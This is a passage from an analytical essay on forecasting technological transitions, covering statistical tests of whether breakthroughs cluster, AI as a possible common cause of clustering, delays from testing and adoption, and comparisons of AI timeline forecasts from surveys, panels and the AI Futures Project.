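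Dates can also agree by accident when they refer to different events. Korotayev remarks that 2029 matches the date Kurzweil had most recently proposed, but according to a footnote, that was Kurzweil's date for human immortality. An average of the dates in the table would not forecast anything, because it would mix dates when a curve goes to infinity with dates when a curve reaches its midpoint and a date when one crosses a threshold. It would also count several analyses of the same population record as separate evidence.

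### Reporting a date

A forecaster should report the range of dates from every model that is defensible on the evidence, and give the preferred model's range as a secondary result. If a curve without a singularity fits about as well, the range should include "never". The forecaster should also name the assumption that moves the date most, so that readers who disagree with it know how to adjust the forecast.

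It should then name an observation that would refute the forecast, and that observation has to be possible well before the date itself.

For the population audit above, a forecaster in 1950 could have predicted that, if growth remained hyperbolic, the curve would reach infinity between about 2005 and 2113, with the date depending most on the exponent. The forecaster could have added that the forecast would fail if the growth rate fell over twenty years without a world war. The growth rate peaked in 1970 and was lower in 1990, so the forecast would have failed by then, fifteen years before the earliest date in its range.

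## Testing whether past breakthroughs came in clusters

A fitted growth curve dates a single break. To judge whether several might arrive close together, a forecaster can start with how past breakthroughs were spaced. Unrelated breakthroughs can still look clustered, because chance leaves some decades crowded and others empty. A test for clustering therefore compares the historical record with what chance alone would produce.

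### Counting breakthroughs per decade

Suppose breakthroughs arrive independently at a steady average rate of μ per decade. The probability of exactly k breakthroughs in a decade is then

e^(−μ)μ^k/k!

where k! is 1 × 2 × … × k. This is the Poisson distribution, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, equals its mean. With an average of two breakthroughs a decade, 14% of decades have none and 5% have five or more.

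The table shows three invented histories. Each has the same ten counts in a different order.

| History | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bunching | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | About 2 a decade, with wide swings |
| Regular waves | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 | Few at first, then a peak around decade 13 |
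| Rising rate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 6 or more a decade |

The mean is 2. The squared distances from it add up to 44, and dividing by nine (one less than the number of decades) gives a variance of 4.9, or 2.4 times the mean. Independent arrivals at a steady rate would produce a ratio that high only about 1% of the time, so the excess variance is good evidence against that pattern. But the variance doesn't depend on the order of the decades, so it can't distinguish between the three histories.

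To tell clustering from a rising rate of breakthroughs, the forecaster first fits a rising rate and checks whether the counts vary around it more than they would if breakthroughs were independent. If they do, the next step is to check whether peaks come at regular intervals and whether decades with many breakthroughs tend to follow one another. If neither pattern appears, the bunching is random and doesn't help predict when the next bunch will come.

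### The dispute over basic innovations

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1939 that industrial capitalism grows in waves of about fifty years, set off by radical innovations such as railways, with upswings beginning in 1787, 1843 and 1898. *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (Kleinknecht, 1987) explains that such waves would be visible in figures for the whole economy only if radical innovations came in clusters. The economist Simon Kuznets objected in 1940 that Schumpeter had neither shown that radical innovations cluster nor explained why they should.

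Schumpeter may not have claimed that unrelated radical innovations cluster, which is what the statistical dispute is about. *Long Waves* (Silverberg, 2003) points out that he described how one radical innovation attracts a swarm of imitators and improvements, which does not imply that unrelated ones arrive together. There is good evidence for such swarms. *A Schumpeterian Renaissance?* (Freeman, 2003), a defence of Schumpeter's influence, cites studies of individual industries that grew explosively around clusters of related innovations.

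In 1975 the economist Gerhard Mensch published a list of "basic innovations", the first commercial uses of fundamentally new products and processes. He found clusters in the depressions of the 1880s and 1930s. He argued that this happened because companies avoid risky new technologies while the old ones are profitable, and turn to the new ones when profits collapse. Freeman, John Clark and Luc Soete objected to how Mensch had selected and dated the innovations. According to Silverberg, Mensch had relied on a 1958 book about inventions that was never intended as a representative sample.

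Kleinknecht tried to average out the compilers' biases by adding together three lists of 133 to 170 innovations each. An innovation on all three lists counted three times, on the theory that agreement showed importance. But the lists were not independent, because Haustein and Neuwirth (1982), in *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents*, had built theirs partly from Mensch's. Their list also put the zip fastener and the ballpoint pen alongside the steam engine and the computer. Repeat counting can also make a random series look clustered, because if every event in a Poisson series counts three times, the mean triples but the variance rises ninefold.

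Kleinknecht found waves rather than Mensch's narrow clusters, and only after the middle of the nineteenth century. On Haustein and Neuwirth's list alone, the average was 0.9 innovations a year in 1861–1881, 1.8 in 1881–1901, 0.8 in 1901–1927 and 1.4 in 1927–1962. Kleinknecht compared the averages of neighbouring periods using t-tests and judged the differences too large to be chance.

Silverberg considers the t-tests a fatal mistake because they assume a normal distribution, while counts of rare events follow a Poisson distribution. The mistake seems minor here, because the drop after 1901 is 2.3 standard errors by Kleinknecht's method and 2.8 if the variance in each period equals the mean, as it does in a Poisson distribution.

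The choice of periods is a more serious problem. Kleinknecht set his boundaries 12 years before the turning points of economic growth because he assumed that innovation leads the economy. Shifts of 10 and 15 years gave similar results, but Silverberg warns that boundaries chosen this way may only separate periods that had more innovations by chance from periods that had fewer. Solomos Solomou, an economic historian, had used Mensch's boundaries on one of the same lists and found an almost perfectly random pattern.

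Kleinknecht's best supporting evidence is a separate collection of about 1,000 patents on 363 important inventions. It shows the same rises and falls between 1881 and 1962, though less sharply. However, this result uses only product patents, and Kleinknecht acknowledges in a note that process patents followed a different pattern.

### Poisson regression

In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) modelled the yearly counts of innovations directly, so they didn't have to choose periods. They merged Haustein and Neuwirth's list with one by the economist J. J. van Duijn, counting each innovation once and using the earliest date given. *Cycles in basic innovations* (de Groot and Franses, 2005), which reused the series, reports that it runs from 1764 to 1976 and has between zero and eight innovations a year.

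In a Poisson regression, the expected number of innovations μ changes smoothly with time t:

μ = e^(a + bt + ct²)

A forecaster who ignored this trend would find strong evidence of clustering even if there were none. De Groot and Franses used a trend without the squared term, and in their fit μ grows by about 1% a year, from 0.3 innovations a year in 1764 to 2.8 in 1976. Even without clustering, that growth would give counts per decade a variance about five times their mean.

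Silverberg and Verspagen then compared the Poisson model with a negative binomial model, in which the rate also varies at random around the trend. The negative binomial fitted significantly better, so some bunching remained. But Silverberg reports that they found no regular period in it and no sign that innovations in one year led to more in the next. They concluded that authors who attributed long waves to clusters of basic innovations had "stretched the statistical evidence too far". Some of the random bunching may also come from how the lists were made, since compilers may have split some inventions into several entries and combined others.

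De Groot and Franses nevertheless reported cycles of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years in the same data. They tried 66 cycle lengths and kept the five that stood out. The 13-year and 34-year cycles were not statistically significant in the combined model. The significance of the other three is probably overstated, because they were picked from so many candidates and because the model has no term for random bunching. The 61-year cycle looks strongest, but the 213-year record covers only three and a half repetitions. Its link to the economy is also doubtful. Before 1850, the low points of all the cycles combined matched the low points of the economic long wave, but from 1883 onward the high points matched them instead.

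Long waves in economic growth would not prove that innovations cluster. Silverberg describes a model in which innovations arrive at random with a constant average rate (a Poisson process) and spread through investment in new equipment. The simulated economy still fluctuates over periods of 40 to 60 years.

### Perez's technological revolutions

The economist Carlota Perez counts linked technologies as a single revolution. One of Silverberg's examples is electronics from the late 1930s to the 1970s, which developed from valves to transistors to integrated circuits. In Perez's account, laws, management and habits suited to the old technologies hold a revolution back at first, and the mismatch causes a long crisis of adjustment. Once institutions have adapted, investment can follow a fairly stable pattern for 20 to 30 years. Her 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, adds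 the role of credit and dates five revolutions from 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908 and 1971.

Counting innovations cannot test most of Perez's theory. Valves and transistors count as two events whether or not one led to the other. The count also records when a technology first reached the market, while the theory concerns how the technology spread and how society changed in response. Francisco Louçã, who wrote the economic history *As Time Goes By* with Freeman, similarly argues in an essay for BBVA OpenMind that total output and prices hide the structural changes that matter most. That may be true, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a historian who decides afterwards which inventions belong together can usually find a bundle.

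If each revolution counts as one event, the revolutions on Perez's list are more evenly spaced than independent arrivals would typically be. The gaps are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 13, whereas independent arrivals would typically give a standard deviation close to the mean. Four gaps are too few to establish a fifty-year cycle, especially when the list comes from a tradition that expected one, but they give no reason to expect two revolutions at once.

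### Sudden jumps in measured progress

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in measurements such as the speed of Atlantic crossings, which depend less on anyone's opinion of an invention's importance. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress, partly by offering a reward and searching online for steep graphs. They then looked for data on these suggestions and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

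AI Impacts measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled, usually assuming that earlier progress had followed a straight line or an exponential curve. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new compound raised it by nearly 60 degrees, which AI Impacts counts as 140 years of progress.

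The researchers found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them longer than a century. Many were in trends too sparse or erratic to extrapolate with any confidence. Only 14 of the jumps longer than a century were clear departures from an established trend, and ten events caused them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BCE)
- the steamship *Great Eastern* (1858)
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable (1858)
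- the second transatlantic telegraph cable (1866)
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon (1918)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919)
- the George Washington Bridge (1931)
- nuclear weapons (1945)
- the intercontinental ballistic missile (1957)
- the superconductor described above (1987)

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked for features that these breakthroughs shared. Four of the ten events involved speed across the Atlantic, where a new technology counted only once it worked over the whole distance. Aircraft improved gradually for years before they could fly that far, and by then they were about four times as fast as ships. Nuclear weapons and the superconductor followed major discoveries in physics. Across all 88 jumps, measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures.

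Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Progress sped up or slowed down sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress in the same technology, though not in others.

Grace did not test the ten events for clustering, but nine of them fall between 1850 and 2019, enough for a rough check. Over those 17 decades, the mean is 0.53 events per decade and the variance is 0.51, almost equal, as a Poisson distribution predicts. With so few events, this check could have detected only extreme clustering. Grace also saw no obvious increase in the rate of jumps since 1800.

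In the study, large, clear jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year, or about 3% per trend over thirty years. This is a weak basis for a general rate because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps, and it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Someone who follows a hundred such trends should expect up to about three jumps in thirty years, even if jumps don't cluster.

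### A starting probability

Perez's list of revolutions is a more relevant starting point than AI Impacts' jumps for breaks that change whole economies. Hanson's transitions between growth modes are larger, but there have been only two in two million years, which is too few to estimate a useful rate. The table assumes an average of one revolution every fifty years and shows how many to expect in thirty years under different patterns.

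| Pattern | None | Two or more | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly every 50 years | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Independent, steady rate | 55% | 12% | 2% |
| Random bunching, variance twice the mean | 66% | 14% | 6% |
| Independent, rate rising 0.5% a year since 1771 | 35% | 29% | 9% |
| Independent, rate rising 1% a year since 1771 | 19% | 49% | 23% |

Random bunching barely changes the chance of two or more revolutions, but it nearly triples the chance of three or more and makes a period with none more likely. A rising rate has a much larger effect. The last two rows use the growth that Silverberg reports for basic innovations, between 0.5% and 1% a year. But the lists of innovations behind that figure may favour recent inventions, as lists of milestones do, and neither Perez's gaps nor Grace's jumps show a clear acceleration.

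A reasonable starting probability for two or more such revolutions within thirty years is therefore 10% to 15%, before considering evidence about particular technologies. With only five past revolutions, uncertainty in the average rate alone means the probability could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

A lower threshold gives a much higher probability. At the rate since 1850, the chance of two or more large, clear jumps in AI Impacts' 38 trends within thirty years is about 47%. But those jumps include the steamship *Great Eastern*, which never filled its cargo holds, so this figure is weak evidence about the chance of several breaks that transform society.

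## Judging whether several transitions will cluster in the coming decades

A starting probability of 10% to 15% for two or more technological revolutions within thirty years is not based on what any particular technology can do. Some forecasters instead name a group of technologies that they expect to transform society together in the 2030s or soon after. Their forecasts are only as credible as their reasons for expecting the technologies to arrive together.

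### Forecasts of a cluster in the 2030s

In 2011 Christopher Magee and the physicist Tessaleno Devezas published "How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?" A singularity in this sense can happen more than once. According to Modis, they studied profound social changes on shorter timescales than his own milestones, some driven by technology and others by people. He cites their work to support his view that complexity will decline. By that account, the paper belongs with the forecasts of a slowdown, and its title is not evidence that several runaway transitions are close.

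Modis's own candidate for a cluster is the milestone he dated to 2033 with his original logistic curve. He suggested that advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, along with a human mission to Mars, could count as one milestone, just as modern physics, radio, electricity, cars and aircraft count as one around 1900. But his method merges events that are close together, so any important advances near 2033 would count as one milestone even if they were unrelated. Modis also considers a very different event for 2033, the first of Boyer's future milestones, in which people devastate other species and the environment.

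His later revision splits this group by making AI its own milestone and putting the next one around 2052. Under the revision, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering must either belong to the AI milestone or arrive about twenty years later than he first suggested.

In *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev offer a theory of when technologies converge. They divide the past 40,000 years into four systems of production: hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, trade and industry, and a "scientific-cybernetic" system that began in the 1950s. Each system goes through six phases, and they find that the relative lengths of the phases stay roughly the same from one system to the next. This lets them date future phases from the finished ones.

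For example, they give the first three phases of hunting and gathering about 10,000, 8,000 and 5,000 years. The first phase of the cybernetic system lasted about 40 years, from 1955 to the mid-1990s. In the same proportions, the second phase would last 32 years and the third 20, ending in about 2027 and 2047. Korotayev gave similar dates, about 2030 and 2055, in an interview with IQ.HSE, a publication of Russia's Higher School of Economics. These projections are sensitive to the date chosen for the end of the first phase. If it ended in 1990 instead of 1995, the third phase would end more than eleven years earlier.

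Korotayev expects medicine, nanotechnology, biotechnology, robotics, information technology and other fields to reinforce one another from about 2030 and produce self-regulating systems. Grinin and colleagues think global ageing will be a major cause, because a growing number of old people will spend more on health, which will reward inventors and speed up progress. But they expect an older society to slow progress by the end of the century.

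Ageing could plausibly lead to more medical research, but it is a poor reason to expect several transitions close together. It builds up over generations, and the predicted wave lasts from the 2030s to the 2060s or 2070s. Korotayev also told IQ.HSE that the boom should be no greater than that of the 1950s and 1960s, when transport, energy, chemistry and molecular biology all advanced. He expects fast progress in only a few isolated areas, which is hard to reconcile with a convergence of many fields.

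The evidence for the date of the slowdown is even weaker. A curve fitted only to past phases has its singularity in 2018. When Korotayev and his colleagues add the phases they expect, the singularity moves to 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. The later date therefore depends heavily on their predictions and can't independently support them.

*The Surprise that Transforms* (2016) bases its forecast on long waves in prices. In its model, prices rise for about a quarter of a century until a crisis of stagflation, which combines high inflation with a stagnant economy. Inflation then falls for another quarter of a century. A full wave takes 55.8 years, and a cluster of innovations follows each peak within a decade. The essay dates these clusters to 1817–25 (canals and early steamboats), 1866–78 (steel and heavy railways), 1921–29 (mass-produced cars and aircraft) and the 1980s (the internet,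 personal computers, mobile phones and email). It forecasts the next peak around 2036, followed by new energy sources, AI, robotics, virtual reality, blockchains and space exploration.

These clusters depend on which stage of a technology's life is used to date it. The essay puts cars and aircraft in the 1920s, when they were being mass-produced, while Modis puts them around 1900, when they were new. The essay's list for the 1980s includes the World Wide Web, which opened to the public in 1991, and Wikipedia, which started in 2001. Mensch dated technologies by first commercial use, and his clusters fell in depressions. Silverberg and Verspagen found no regular period.

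AI also arrived too early for this model, since it was already in wide use ten years before the predicted peak. A supporter could answer that AI will transform the economy only after 2036, but that would mean choosing the stage that fits the model, as the essay did with cars.

The essay expresses doubt that anyone can predict technologies far ahead. Forecasters in the 1950s expected people on Mars and cheap nuclear power, but did not foresee biotechnology or the internet. The essay's confident claims about timing are based on a handful of past waves.

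All of these forecasts point to the 2030s, but they are not independent evidence. Grinin and colleagues use methods developed by Panov and Modis. The lists of technologies are similar because the forecasters chose fields that looked promising when they wrote. Bellina and colleagues object more generally that people who treat a fitted singularity as a sign of coming transitions often extrapolate growth without direct evidence that it will continue. A forecast of a cluster also needs evidence that something will cause the technologies to advance at the same time.

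### Why a common cause matters

Suppose three transitions will each happen in the next hundred years. Each is equally likely to happen in any of those years, and none affects the others. They form a ten-year cluster if the last comes no more than ten years after the first.

Let w be the length of the window as a fraction of the century, which is 0.1 here. Once one transition has happened, the probability that the other two both follow within the window is w². Any of the three can come first, which gives roughly 3w². A small correction for windows that run past the end of the century makes the exact probability

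3w² − 2w³ = 0.03 − 0.002 = 0.028

or 2.8%.

Now suppose there is a 50% chance that one cause brings all three together, and that otherwise they are independent. The probability of a cluster becomes

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.514

or about 51%. Almost all of this comes from the common cause. Even a 3% chance of such a cause would double the original probability, so a forecaster learns more by studying possible common causes than by refining the date of each transition.

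The calculation assumes that the cause takes full effect immediately. A more realistic cause would speed up progress without making everything happen together. If progress were twice as fast, changes that would have taken a century would take fifty years. The same formula would then apply, but the ten-year window would be a fifth of the period instead of a tenth.

| Speed of progress | Time for a century of change | Chance of a ten-year cluster at that speed | Chance if the speed-up itself is 50% likely |
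|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 years | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 2 times | 50 years | 10% | 7% |
| 3 times | 33 years | 22% | 12% |
| 5 times | 20 years | 50% | 26% |
| 10 times | 10 years | 100% | 51% |

Even if progress doubled in speed across a whole economy, which would be extraordinary, a ten-year cluster would be unlikely. Reaching the 51% probability would take a tenfold speed-up in all three technologies.

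### AI as the common cause

AI is a better candidate for a cause of clustering than ageing or price waves because one AI system can work on medicine, materials and software, and its owner can run many copies at once. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in 2025 that automated research could compress decades of progress into a much shorter time. If that happened in many fields, transitions that would otherwise be decades apart could arrive close together.

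Much of the debate about AI concerns the narrower question of whether AI will rapidly improve itself. *Against the singularity hypothesis* argues that the case for this rests on inadequately supported assumptions about growth. Davidson and a co-author defend the idea against recent critics in *rebooting the singularity*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) asks whether the process has already begun, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025.

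A cluster depends on faster research spreading beyond AI and leading to technologies people use. An AI system could bring several transitions forward by doing useful research in several fields, even if it never improved its own design. Self-improvement alone might not produce a cluster, because AI software could improve very quickly while hospitals and power stations changed little for years.

*Making AI Inevitable*, written in January 2025, describes the argument over whether advanced AI would transform society as a disagreement more about the history of technology than about AI itself. At the time, there was little direct evidence of AI speeding up a whole field of research, though some has since come from mathematics.

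### Mathematics in 2026

djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of results from AI systems. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

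At the average pace of 1992 to 2025, 32 resolutions would have taken more than 34 years, so AI compressed decades of progress in this field into months. The new pace, equal to 64 a year, was 16 times the old annual record.

The count avoids some problems with lists of milestones, because mentions in papers measure importance more objectively than a compiler's memory does, and a resolved problem has a fairly clear date. The results also don't support the idea that AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

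AI was a common cause within mathematics, too. In October and November 2026, AI systems helped settle major problems in number theory, analysis and the theory of computation. People had worked on these problems for decades using different methods, and there was no reason to expect solutions in the same season until one kind of system could work on all of them.

At 64 a year, the 68 problems left on this list would run out in just over a year, and they may be harder than the ones already resolved. The pace will therefore slow soon even if AI systems keep improving, just as a benchmark score flattens near 100%.

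The larger difficulty is that a technological transition requires more than solving a problem. A proof may eventually lead to a useful technology, but finding it doesn't immediately change the economy. The mathematics results are strong evidence that AI can speed up research, but much weaker evidence about the stages that follow.

Mathematicians can also check a proof without waiting for anything to happen in the world. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI published both versions eight days after the discovery, according to its account in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

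The same speed is most likely in other fields where a computer can check the result, such as programming and algorithm design. It is less likely where researchers have to grow cells, build a reactor or follow patients for several years, because AI may suggest the right experiment sooner but somebody still has to carry it out.

### Experiments, manufacturing, regulation and adoption

The next table covers three hypothetical technologies that start at the same time. It shows how many years each one needs for research, for testing and approval, and for construction and adoption.

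| Technology | Research | Testing and approval | Construction and adoption | Total | Total with research 10 times faster | Total with every stage 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Medicine | 10 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 16 | 2.5 |
| Energy | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 31 | 4 |

Faster research alone brings each of the three technologies forward by seven to nine years, but it shortens the gap between the first and last only from 30 years to 28. If every stage is ten times faster, all three arrive within three years of each other. AI could therefore make every transition come sooner without creating a cluster if it speeds up only research.

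Past delays after the research stage have been long and have varied in length. Korotayev told IQ.HSE that discoveries in fundamental physics peaked in the 1920s and 1930s and that their economic benefits came in the 1950s and 1960s. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire cites a delay of about ten years between the introduction of personal computers and the rise in workers' productivity. According to *The Surprise that Transforms*, the basic techniques of fracking were known for decades before economic conditions made large-scale use worthwhile.

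The need for experiments can limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful. LePoire notes that physicists have yet to identify 95% of the mass and energy in the universe, and that they now need huge streams of data to find rare events. Better reasoning may extract more from the data they have, but some of the missing information will have to come from new instruments. Experiments can also take time that reasoning can't shorten, as when a trial has to run for five years to show whether a drug still works after that long.

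Simulation can replace some experiments. LePoire credits the revival of interest in fusion power to computer models that combine several physical processes. Simulation works best where scientists know the governing laws and can calculate their effects. In much of biology they don't know all the relevant interactions, so a simulated patient can't yet replace a real one. AI could still save a lot of time by choosing better treatments to test, so that fewer trials fail.

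Manufacturing can also delay new technologies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, chip makers changed their production lines and were slow to change them back, and assembly lines in other industries had to stop. Such a shortage affects many industries at once, so it can slow technologies down without breaking up a cluster. If three technologies all wait ten years for the same chips or electricity, they arrive late but still together. A cluster breaks up when the delays differ, as they do when a medicine needs a long trial and a computer program does not.

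Regulation and public opinion usually cause uneven delays of that kind. *The Surprise that Transforms* describes how the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima nearly stopped the spread of nuclear power in the West, while China, India and Russia kept building reactors. Western engineers already knew how to build them, so faster research would not have prevented the delay. The example suggests that several technologies could transform one country at about the same time, while another country adopts them decades apart.

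Fast progress may slow adoption. LePoire points out that businesses like to plan ahead, and that rapid change makes their investments obsolete sooner. A hospital or factory may put off buying a machine if it expects a much better one next year. New technologies can also fail in unexpected ways when millions of people use them, and these failures take time to appear and to fix.

AI could reduce these obstacles by controlling laboratory robots, helping regulators review evidence, and designing machines that are easier to build. But for the transitions to cluster, AI would have to speed up the slowest stage of each technology by enough to make their total times similar. The mathematics results provide no evidence about whether it could, because mathematics doesn't have those stages.

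### Revising the starting probability

If technological revolutions occur once every fifty years on average, a thirty-year period will have an average of 0.6 of them. If AI sped up the whole process from research to adoption, the average would rise in proportion. The table applies the Poisson distribution to several possible rates.

| Rate compared with the past | Two or more revolutions in thirty years | Three or more |
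|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12% | 2% |
| 2 times | 34% | 12% |
| 3 times | 54% | 27% |
| 5 times | 80% | 58% |

A forecaster has to decide how likely each rate is. Weights of 50% for no change, 30% for a doubling and 20% for a fivefold increase give a 32% chance of two or more revolutions and a 16% chance of three or more. These weights are judgments, but reasonable ones. The example of mathematics is evidence that research can speed up far more than fivefold. The record of testing, construction and adoption is a good reason to leave half the weight on no change. The 32% estimate depends most on the fivefold case, which contributes half of it despite having only a fifth of the weight.

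The result also depends on whether AI counts as one of the revolutions. On Perez's list, the latest revolution began in 1971 with information technology, and AI could be a continuation of it. In that case, two more revolutions would have to arrive within the thirty years. If AI is a new revolution in this period, only one more is needed, and with the same weights the probability rises to 63%. Two forecasters could therefore agree about every technology and still give very different answers, so each should say how they count AI.

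The best early evidence would be how long new technologies take to get from a working design to widespread use. If that time fell sharply in medicine and energy as well as in software, the fivefold rate would deserve more weight. If AI produced many more designs but trials, approvals and construction took as long as before, the designs would pile up and the transitions would still arrive years apart.

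## Comparing growth-curve dates with other long-range forecasts

Roodman's model of the world economy, a survey of AI researchers and a panel of skilled forecasters all gave the date 2047, but for different events. In Roodman's model, it is the median year in which simulated output becomes infinite. The researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecasters expect most of their panel to agree by then that AI has overtaken professionals at non-physical work, assuming this happens before 2100.

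### Matching the events

Some of the events that forecasters date have a natural order. AI systems would probably take over research at an AI company before they could do all office work, and machines would need even longer to do all physical work. Growth of 30% a year would probably come late in this sequence, because factories and power stations take time to build. Two forecasts of different events conflict only if they put the later event first. Someone can expect fully automated AI research in 2027 and still accept Roodman's even chance of 30% growth by 2043.

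The date when a growth curve reaches infinite output does not belong in this order, because it is at most a date by which the trend must end. A forecast that AI progress reaches its midpoint in 2024 conflicts with a forecast that AI research accelerates in 2027, even though the dates are close, because growth slows after a midpoint.

Forecasts about AI also differ in which event they date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, points out that an AI "timeline" can end when a system has certain abilities, when it affects the physical world, when people no longer take part in AI research, or when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Some forecasters don't name an event. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* ends its predictions with "AGI 2027" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, objects that the report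 doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could score the prediction a year later.

Forecasts of similar events can differ widely even when the events are carefully defined. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers. They gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put full automation of every occupation at 2116, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is largely a set of tasks. The survey agrees with Roodman's 2047 only on the question about tasks.

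### Surveys, panels and platforms

The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from the previous year's survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a smaller change between older surveys, from 2058 among researchers questioned in 2016 to 2060 in a new sample in 2019. But researchers who answered in both years moved their combined forecast from 2062 to 2076, so the similar dates from the two samples did not mean that researchers' views had stayed the same.

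A survey date also comes partly from a fitted curve. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a probability distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions. If someone gives a 10% chance within ten years, 20% within twenty and 35% within fifty, they haven't given a date for 50%, so that date depends on which distribution the analyst chooses.

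The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and 264 of the experts and superforecasters had also answered the first one in 2025.

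According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' corresponding median was 2047.

Quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts seem more confident than they are. If the condition has an 80% chance of holding, an overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%. The conditional forecast reaches that level roughly halfway between 2050 and 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057. The overall chance by 2039 is 20% (0.25 × 0.8). These conversions are rough because they combine medians from different experts.

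The question also depends on when people agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives. An earlier LEAP survey with a similar design caused confusion. Respondents estimated what share of panelists would later choose each of three scenarios as the best description of 2030, and the first report treated these estimates as the scenarios' probabilities. But someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose rapid progress may still think it very unlikely that a majority will. After readers objected, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

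Participants on prediction platforms can change their forecasts at any time, so a figure from one needs a date. According to an undated summary in Longterm Wiki, forecasters on the platform Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2031, whereas in 2020 the median forecast was 50 years away. These figures show how far opinion on the platform had moved, but they don't replace its current forecast or the exact wording of its question.

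### The AI Futures Project's model

Models of AI development use the causes of an event to estimate its date. Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report, from the early 2020s, used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power it would take to build a system with human abilities, and when developers could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits the report with foreseeing the AI boom, but no longer considers its date in the 2050s plausible.

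The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The project's current model tracks effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency. As effective compute grows, AI systems automate coding and then "research taste", the judgment needed to choose good experiments. This automation speeds up software progress, which raises effective compute further.

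The group dates several milestones:

- An automated coder is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work.

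The model still needs an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The group originally based this estimate on METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call that method's weaknesses huge, because nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate the gain in engineers' speed from using AI, which is 0.5 if engineers work 1.5 times as fast. The forecaster estimates how quickly this gain doubles and extends the trend to the level expected of an automated coder. The model therefore includes a growth curve, although its date marks when a threshold is reached rather than when a quantity becomes infinite.

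The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%.

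On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

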